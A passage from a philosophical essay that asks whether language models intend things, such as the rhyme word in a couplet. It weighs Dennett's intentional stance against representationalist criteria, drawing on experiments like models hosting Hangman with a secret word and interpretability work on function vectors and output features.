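*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, January 2026) gives better evidence about whether a model keeps a choice over time. The researchers had four open models host Hangman, in which the host thinks of a word and a player guesses its letters. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they told the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was one particular word, either the revealed one or another that fitted the letters so far. A model passed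 if it hadn't given the word away earlier, said yes to the revealed word, and said no to all the others.

All four models reason in writing before they reply, but in the basic version of the test they lost this reasoning after each turn, as they would in a standard chat application. In a second version, the model could read all its earlier reasoning. In a third, it kept a short private note, which it rewrote every turn. The table gives the share of 50 games each model passed.

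| What the model could read | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| The conversation and its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| The conversation and a private note | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The results here separate the two parts of commitment, settling a question and stability. A model may well settle the question by choosing a word while it reasons in the first turn. The choice isn't stable, though, because the reasoning is gone by the next turn and the model has no record of the word. Baldelli and colleagues tried copying the conversation at different points, from two to eight turns, and their conclusions stayed the same. They also documented the problem in commercial chatbots running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

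In a second task, the models played patients with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. The private note helped three of the four models here too. Qwen3-32B passed only 18 per cent of the time with the note and 12 per cent without it. Without the note, it often gave the illness away in the conversation.

The private note shows that a model can keep to a choice once it has written the choice down, but not that it can hold a choice in its internal state alone. In Hangman, the note is text the model has already produced, and it narrows what the model writes next. The word "starving" may have the same effect in the couplet.

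Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model whose only input is the conversation can't guarantee a consistent secret while keeping the player uncertain about it. Suppose that "jazz" and "fuzz" both fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses the letter J. The correct answer is yes if the secret is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model assigns the same probabilities to its possible answers, and these can't be right for both words.

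The proof assumes that the secret could have been "jazz" in one game and "fuzz" in another after exactly the same conversation, so it rules out only a hidden choice that varies between identical conversations, not one that the conversation determines. Suppose a model's secret was always "jazz" after a particular opening. The network would compute the same state from that opening every turn, and its answers would all fit "jazz", but a player who didn't know about this pattern would still have to guess. In these experiments, the models seldom fixed a secret this way.

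The same restriction applies to the couplet. If the model makes a choice at the line break, it makes the same one every time. If that choice is "rabbit", every line that ends in "habit" is a failed attempt at "rabbit", and we should be able to find signs that the model was still trying to end the line with "rabbit".

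## The intentional stance and representationalist criteria compared

Such signs could appear in the model's text or in its internal states. Philosophers disagree about which of these would make it true that the model intended "rabbit". On the intentional stance view, a system has an intention if ascribing that intention is the best way to predict its behaviour. Representationalists think the system must also contain a state with the right content and causal role.

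### Intentions as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of the behavioural view. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. We predict how a stone will fall from the laws of physics, and when an alarm clock will ring from what its makers designed it to do. Someone playing against a chess computer can't use either method, because its circuits and program are too complicated to follow during a game. Instead, she assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, so she works out its best move and expects it to make that move. Dennett calls this third strategy the intentional stance, and he holds that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires.

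A lectern doesn't meet this standard, because we already knew it would stay where it is without saying that it wants to. Human behaviour does meet it, and Dennett argues that even observers who could do without the strategy would miss something. He imagines Martians who predict every human movement from physics. When a stockbroker phones in an order for shares, they foresee exactly how her fingers will move. But unless they also see that she wants the shares, they won't notice that different movements, such as writing a letter, would have led to the same purchase.

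Dennett explains in "Real Patterns" (1991) what makes such a pattern real. One of his examples is a set of pictures made of 900 dots. Blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones, but a random share of the dots have the wrong colour. We could record a picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or we could record the rule for the blocks and list the exceptions. If a share e of the dots are wrong, the number of bits the list needs is about

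900 × H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Listing the wrong dots takes about 422 bits if 10 per cent are wrong and about 730 if 25 per cent are. At 50 per cent, the list takes 900 bits, as many as the complete record, so the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than the complete record, even if the description has exceptions and nobody has thought of it yet.

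Ascribing an intention to a model can shorten the description of its behaviour in the same way. The imaginary systems Scales and Compass both end 70 per cent of their lines in "rabbit". If we say that Compass intends to end with "rabbit", we also predict that it will usually return to that word after an unhelpful opening such as "Stealing carrots". Ascribing the same intention to Scales would lead us to a false prediction. We can therefore use the intentional stance to tell the two systems apart without looking inside them.

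*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* defends this approach for language models. It notes that researchers already describe these models, unlike most computer programs, in mental terms, and argues that Dennett's theory can justify doing so.

We could predict many of a model's couplets equally well by taking the intentional stance towards an imaginary poet and asking what a competent poet would write next. So even if the pattern in the text is real, the intention could belong to the model or only to the kind of author it imitates.

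### Guaranteeing the outcome

If Alice waters her plants to make them grow, she has no reason to water them once she knows that they will grow anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build a definition of intention on this idea. (Their lead author is not the Ward who distinguished triggers from directive representations.) In its simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome o by an action a if some alternative action a′ would be just as good for the agent once o was guaranteed:

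U(a) ≤ U(a′ with o guaranteed)

Here U is how good the result is for the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growth is worth 5 to Alice and the effort of watering subtracts 1. Watering is then worth 4, and doing nothing is worth 0. If growth were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 5, more than watering, so she intends the growth. Watering also wets the garden path, but if a wet path were guaranteed, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so the wet path is a side effect, even if she foresees it.

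People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice may give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes such that, if they were guaranteed anyway, another action would be just as good. That set includes all three benefits but not the newsletter the charity sends her.

We can't usually measure what is good for a language model, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree for an ideal agent, one that always chooses the best policy when its environment changes and switches policy only if it gains from the switch.

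They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When they instructed it to make the user say "banana", it answered a question about breakfast by hinting at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that this was a good choice, but if the user had mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. By the definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

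The definition is hard to apply to language models because guaranteeing an outcome often means adding a sentence to the prompt, which can change the output for other reasons. In an example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More probably, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. A system that only predicted what a helpful person would write could also change its answer after such a sentence.

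The test is hard to apply to the carrot couplet for another reason. Suppose we told a model that a printer would add "rabbit" to the end of whatever it wrote. A poet in that position would no longer need the earlier words to bring about the ending, but would still want to write "His hunger was like a starving" because the line has to make sense with "rabbit" at the end. The test works better for outcomes, like the growth of Alice's plants, that are worth having however they come about.

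Even a clear result would concern only the intention with which a system acts. Ward and colleagues distinguish this from an intention for the future. For example, Alice can water her plants to make them grow without having decided to do so in advance. Likewise, a model could choose "starving" to lead to "rabbit" even if it had not settled on "rabbit" at the line break.

### Matching an inner state to a list of roles

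Representationalists doubt that behaviour alone could ever be enough for intention. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say. We could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent speaker, yet few people would say that it intends anything. Dennett's defenders can answer that the list would be too long for any machine to store. But the example still suggests that whether a system has intentions depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

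When we say that Mira went to the bakery because she intended to, we seem to name a cause of her going. Representationalists take this literally and look for the cause. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers take a candidate state, list the roles that philosophers associate with each of belief, desire and intention, and check whether the state matches exactly one list.

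Iwan Williams applies this method to language models by comparing their states with five properties of human intentions, as he explains in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. Two are directive function and commitment. A third is distality, which means that an intention can concern the next moment or something far ahead, such as retiring in thirty years. A fourth is abstraction. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of steps, while someone who intends to get a well-paid job leaves almost all the details open. The last is planning in Bratman's sense, as when someone who intends to go on holiday next summer has to buy tickets at some point.

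One of his two candidates is the function vector, a pattern inside the network that makes it perform a particular task. Researchers find it by giving a model prompts such as "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", where the right next word is "down". They identify the attention heads that contribute most to getting such prompts right, average each head's output over many prompts for the same task, and add up the averages to get the function vector. When they insert this vector into the model's state and give it a single word, such as "common", without any examples, the model produces "rare". Other function vectors make it translate English words into Spanish or name the capitals of countries. A function vector therefore represents something like a type of task, whatever word the task calls for in a given case.

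The other candidate is the output feature, which makes a model more likely to write a particular word. The "rabbit" feature in the carrot couplet is an example. The table gives Williams's assessment of the two candidates.

| Property | Function vectors | Output features |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | They bring about a task, though training may not have selected them for this | They help to bring about a word, with the same doubt about training |
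| Distality | Fairly good evidence | Fairly good evidence |
| Abstraction | Fairly good evidence | Fairly good evidence |
| Planning | The research did not examine how they affect one another | A feature for the rhyme activates features for particular rhyming words, and these shape the line |
| Commitment | Weak | Weak, because features for competing words are active together |

So far, distality has been shown only over short distances. According to Friedman and Duede, the evidence covers outcomes at least ten tokens later, about the length of a line of verse. The evidence for planning is also limited, because "rabbit" is a way of rhyming with "grab it" rather than a step towards doing so. Activating it is more like choosing a holiday destination than buying the ticket. Bratman would count both as filling in a plan, but only buying the ticket shows means-end reasoning.

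Williams concludes that language models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ in important ones, above all in commitment. He suspects that there may be no clear answer to whether these states are intentions.

We can't improve on this by counting how many of the five properties a state has, because the properties depend on one another. Williams himself points out that planning needs some commitment and that abstract intentions need planning most. The richer properties also presuppose a directive function. If the "rabbit" state were only a forecast, it could still represent a distant word abstractly, but that would not make it intention-like.

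### What the two traditions have in common

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask what each tradition requires of a language model. They call Dennett's tradition interpretationism. They ask separately whether the models have internal representations of the world and whether the models have stable dispositions to act, rather than looking for intentions directly. They argue that nearly every theory of belief and desire relies on some combination of such representations and dispositions.

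They think the answer to the first question is yes. The models have states that carry information about the world and affect what they write. Some of these states have a structure that mirrors what they represent, as with colours and directions, and the states were produced by training, which is a selective process. The models also seem able to use such states in reasoning about the world. One of their examples is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's states, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

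Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have dispositions to act. The answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. Models' behavior in games suggests that they sometimes are, but doesn't establish it. Interpretationists and representationalists both need to answer this question, so a representationalist can't count a state as an intention just because it stands for "rabbit".

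Goldstein and Levinstein take questions about representation to be mainly about the network, and questions about action mainly about the chatbot that people build by sampling from it. If intentions require both representations and actions, it is a mistake to look for them in the network alone. This supports the reply to Keshet that any commitment might belong to the network and sampler together.

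### The same list applied to the brain

If the human brain fails the list too, we might suspect that the list is unfair to language models. Several neuroscientists have said that activity in the supplementary motor area, a brain area that helps prepare movements, is the physical form of an intention. In *Weighing in on decisions in the brain*, Waller (2021) asks whether they are right.

The proposal goes back to Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s. Libet asked people to watch a fast clock and move a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. Afterwards, they reported where the clock hand had been when they first became aware of intending to move. Electrical activity over the supplementary motor area began to build up about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported becoming aware of the intention only about 200 milliseconds before moving. Researchers later studied epilepsy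 patients who had electrodes in their brains, and used the activity of 256 neurons in this area to predict the moment of awareness with 80 per cent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before it occurred. Stimulating the area can also give people an urge to move.

Like the evidence about rhyme, this evidence comes from both reading a state and changing it. It also raises the problem of competing options. In another experiment, people had to press a left or right button quickly after a cue shown too briefly to notice. When the cue pointed right but they pressed left, their brains first prepared to move the right hand. Furstenberg calls this an intention that the person didn't carry out. But it could also be a tendency that never became a decision, just as a "habit" feature can be active in a line that ends in "rabbit".

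Waller compares the activity with a list of roles that, like Williams, she takes from the philosophy of action. She concludes that the activity has some of the roles an intention plays in planning before an action, but finds little support for its having an intention's role in carrying the action out. The "rabbit" state is somewhat different, in that interventions show fairly clearly that it affects what Claude writes, but there is less reason to think that it settles anything.

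It is more natural to conclude from Waller's study that researchers have looked at the wrong activity, or that an intention is spread over many parts of the brain, than that people have no intentions. We should allow for the same possibilities in a language model, where the "rabbit" feature may be only a fragment of a larger state. But the comparison is limited, because we are still trying to find out whether models have intentions at all. We already have good reason to think that people do, wherever their intentions turn out to be, because they make plans, explain them and keep to them.

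### Doubts about inner evidence and about measurement

Friedman and Duede argue that evidence from inner states is too fragile unless researchers also test behaviour across many contexts. Their main example concerns belief. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. To tell acceptance from belief, we have to see whether she still treats him as innocent outside the trial, for example when deciding whether to lend him money. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones can't make this distinction. Some early probes did not even detect truth in general. Researchers had trained them on affirmative sentences, and they failed on sentences containing "not".

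They also borrow an example from biology. Some fish sense their surroundings through weak electric fields. By applying signals to a fish's whole body, researchers worked out how the fish avoid jamming one another. The researchers realised that prey produces a more local signal only after they watched the fish hunt. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Studies of planning in language models may miss mechanisms in a similar way, since many of them rely on short couplets and single sentences.

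Friedman and Duede use the same argument against Williams's doubts about commitment. People often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another available. A traveller who has decided to go to Denmark may pay extra for an exchangeable ticket. Her fallback affects how she carries out her plan, but she has still decided on Denmark. Similarly, a model could be committed to "rabbit" even if "habit" influences the middle of a line. This is a fair reply to the argument from two active features, but we would still need evidence that "habit" is only the fallback.

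To get such evidence, they recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. Inserting "Stealing carrots" is a fairly severe test of commitment to "rabbit", because the undecided system fails it 90 per cent of the time with the invented figures for Scales and Compass.

Researchers can vary the model's training, the wording of the prompt, the available tools and the length of the conversation. The length can matter a great deal. Friedman and Duede describe experiments in which models gave their opinion on a question, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models read or debated more about such topics, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. So a state that looks like a stable intention in a two-line poem might not last through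 a long conversation.

These are good reasons to test behaviour more widely, but they don't show that behaviour should always come first. The large Qwen3 and Llama-3 models that Ma and Rui tested can write rhyming couplets, just as Gemma-3-27B can. They had to replace internal states to discover that the line break controls the rhyme in Gemma but not in the others. Friedman and Duede accept that such methods are useful, so their disagreement with representationalists is mostly about emphasis.

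Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure objectively whether a system has a goal. They criticise behavioural measures by imagining a mouse in a maze. Suppose we measure how far the mouse is seeking cheese by how closely its movements match the best way of reaching it. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so the measure can't distinguish a searching mouse from a wandering one. Even if there is some cheese, the mouse might want that piece, any cheese or just food. More experiments would rule out some of these possibilities, but each one can be divided further.

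The model's goal in writing the couplet could likewise be the word "rabbit", an animal that fits the poem, any rhyme for "grab it" or a couplet that the user will like. Experiments can distinguish some of these possibilities. For example, when activating the "rabbit" feature led Claude to write "a timid hare", the feature seemed to stand for the animal. No series of experiments will determine the goal completely, but the same is true of people. Mira can intend to buy bread even if there is no fact about whether she intends to buy a round loaf.

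Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside a system because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This shows how hard it is to read a goal from the weights of a network we know nothing else about. The result is less relevant to the couplet experiments, which compare temporary states within a single network. In those experiments, researchers can find the pattern for "rabbit" in one poem and use it in another.

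Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system, which is more useful for thinking about rhyme. A shopper with a list doesn't have to remember what is on it. Likewise, a model that attends to "grab it" in the first line as it nears the end of the second may not need to store a rhyme word in the meantime, because the first line already contains the information.

They conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system. Dennett would agree that two interpretations can fit the same behaviour equally well, and that there may be no further fact about which is correct. Some interpretations are still better than others. We can describe the dotted pictures in several ways, but no description will usefully compress a picture whose dots are completely random. In that sense, how well a description of goals fits a system is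 objective, even if more than one description fits.

Some researchers now combine both kinds of evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares a language model's moves in a grid with the best possible moves and analyses the model's internal representations. The model's performance varied with the difficulty of the grid but held up when the researchers transformed the grid without making it harder. This makes it more plausible that the model was pursuing the goal square and not just repeating familiar moves.

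### Four cases

We compare the two views on the four cases below. In each, a model has written a couplet that ends in "rabbit", and we ask what it intended.

| Case | Intentional stance | Representationalist list |
|---|---|---|
| "Rabbit" is readable in advance, but the model doesn't use it | The readable word is irrelevant; the model may still intend to rhyme | The readable state is not an intention |
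| The model rhymes well but represents no word in advance | It intends to rhyme, if it does so despite obstacles | It had no advance intention to write "rabbit"; it intended to rhyme only if some state represents that aim |
| A state controls the ending but not the words before it | It intends to end with "rabbit", if the ending is reliable | The state directs the output but does little planning |
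| A state controls the ending and the words before it, but leaves "habit" open | It intends to end with one of the two words | The state is intention-like but lacks commitment |

In the case of the idle word, representationalists and those who take the intentional stance reach nearly the same verdict for different reasons. A representationalist denies that the state is an intention because it has no effect on the ending. Someone who takes the intentional stance has no reason to count it as one, because a state that changes nothing can't improve the prediction of behaviour we could already make from the first line. Either might still ascribe an intention to rhyme, based on other states or on behaviour.

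The views disagree most when a model rhymes well without representing any word in advance. Gemma-2-2B came close to this when it improvised the ending of the carrot couplet. Dennett quoted the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing in the rival program represented this aim. The tendency came from many rules working together, but it was real, and an opponent could exploit it. If a model keeps rhyming when someone changes the topic, the metre or the opening of the line, on Dennett's view we can say that it intends to rhyme.

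A representationalist would call this a tendency and reserve "intention" for cases in which some state represents the aim. The model might have such a state without representing "rabbit". A function vector for rhyming, if one exists, would represent the task but not a particular word. The representationalist could then agree that the model intends to rhyme but deny that it intended to write any particular word before the last step, when it chose one.

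Hanna and Ameisen's larger Qwen models are an example of the third case, because steering them changed the rhyme without making the earlier words fit it better. Of the items on Williams's list, this result counts most against planning. But not every intention has to shape what comes before it. A wedding guest can decide to end his speech with "Cheers!" and prepare nothing, because the word fits after almost any speech. "Rabbit" fits far fewer lines, so a state that aims at it without preparing for it will often fail. The more often it fails, the less we gain by predicting that the model will end with that word.

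In the last case, the state controls both the ending and the path but leaves two endings open, as in Scales. Someone who takes the intentional stance can say that Scales intends to end its line with "rabbit" or "habit", since this predicts its behaviour better than naming either word alone. A representationalist can accept this too, because intentions can be abstract. If Scales intends to write one of the two words, it has settled on something, just as a person can decide to go abroad before choosing between Denmark and Thailand, but it does not intend to write "rabbit" in particular. Williams's verdict on commitment is therefore stronger as a claim about particular words than as a claim about whether the model has settled on anything at all.

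### Whether the dispute is about facts or about a word

Part of the dispute is factual. We can observe a model in only a limited number of situations, and people who agree about what it does in all of these may disagree about what it would do in others. Evidence about its internal states can help settle such disagreements. Suppose two models rhyme equally well in ordinary couplets, but one chooses its rhyme word at the line break and the other only at the last step. If the first line ended in a word with very few rhymes, we would expect the model that chooses early to do better, because it can build a sentence towards one of those rhymes. The other may reach the end of its line with no rhyme that fits. A follower of Dennett should therefore welcome evidence about internal states, since it improves predictions of behaviour.

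Two people could know exactly how Gemma-2-2B writes its couplets, and agree on what it would do with any first line, but still disagree about whether it intends to rhyme or only tends to. Further experiments would not settle this disagreement, because the two people would be using different standards for the word "intention".

The choice of standard can still matter, because people want the concept for different purposes. Dennett's standard is enough for someone who only needs to predict a chatbot's replies, but someone who wants to detect a hidden plan before the model acts on it needs an inner state to examine, not just a pattern in behaviour. Philosophers of language often hold that a speaker asserts something only if she intends to, so the standard also affects whether chatbots count as making assertions. Writing about art, Williams, Rajcic, Søgaard and several colleagues distinguish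 three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist must have, and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models.

The word "intend" also carries expectations from how we use it about people. If someone tells us a model intends to end its line with "rabbit", we expect it to return to "rabbit" after an awkward word and to stop favouring "habit" once it has chosen. A representationalist list makes these expectations explicit, so researchers can test each one. If the model turned out to work like Scales, we could still say that it intended "rabbit", but we would have to warn people not to expect it to return to that word after "Stealing carrots".
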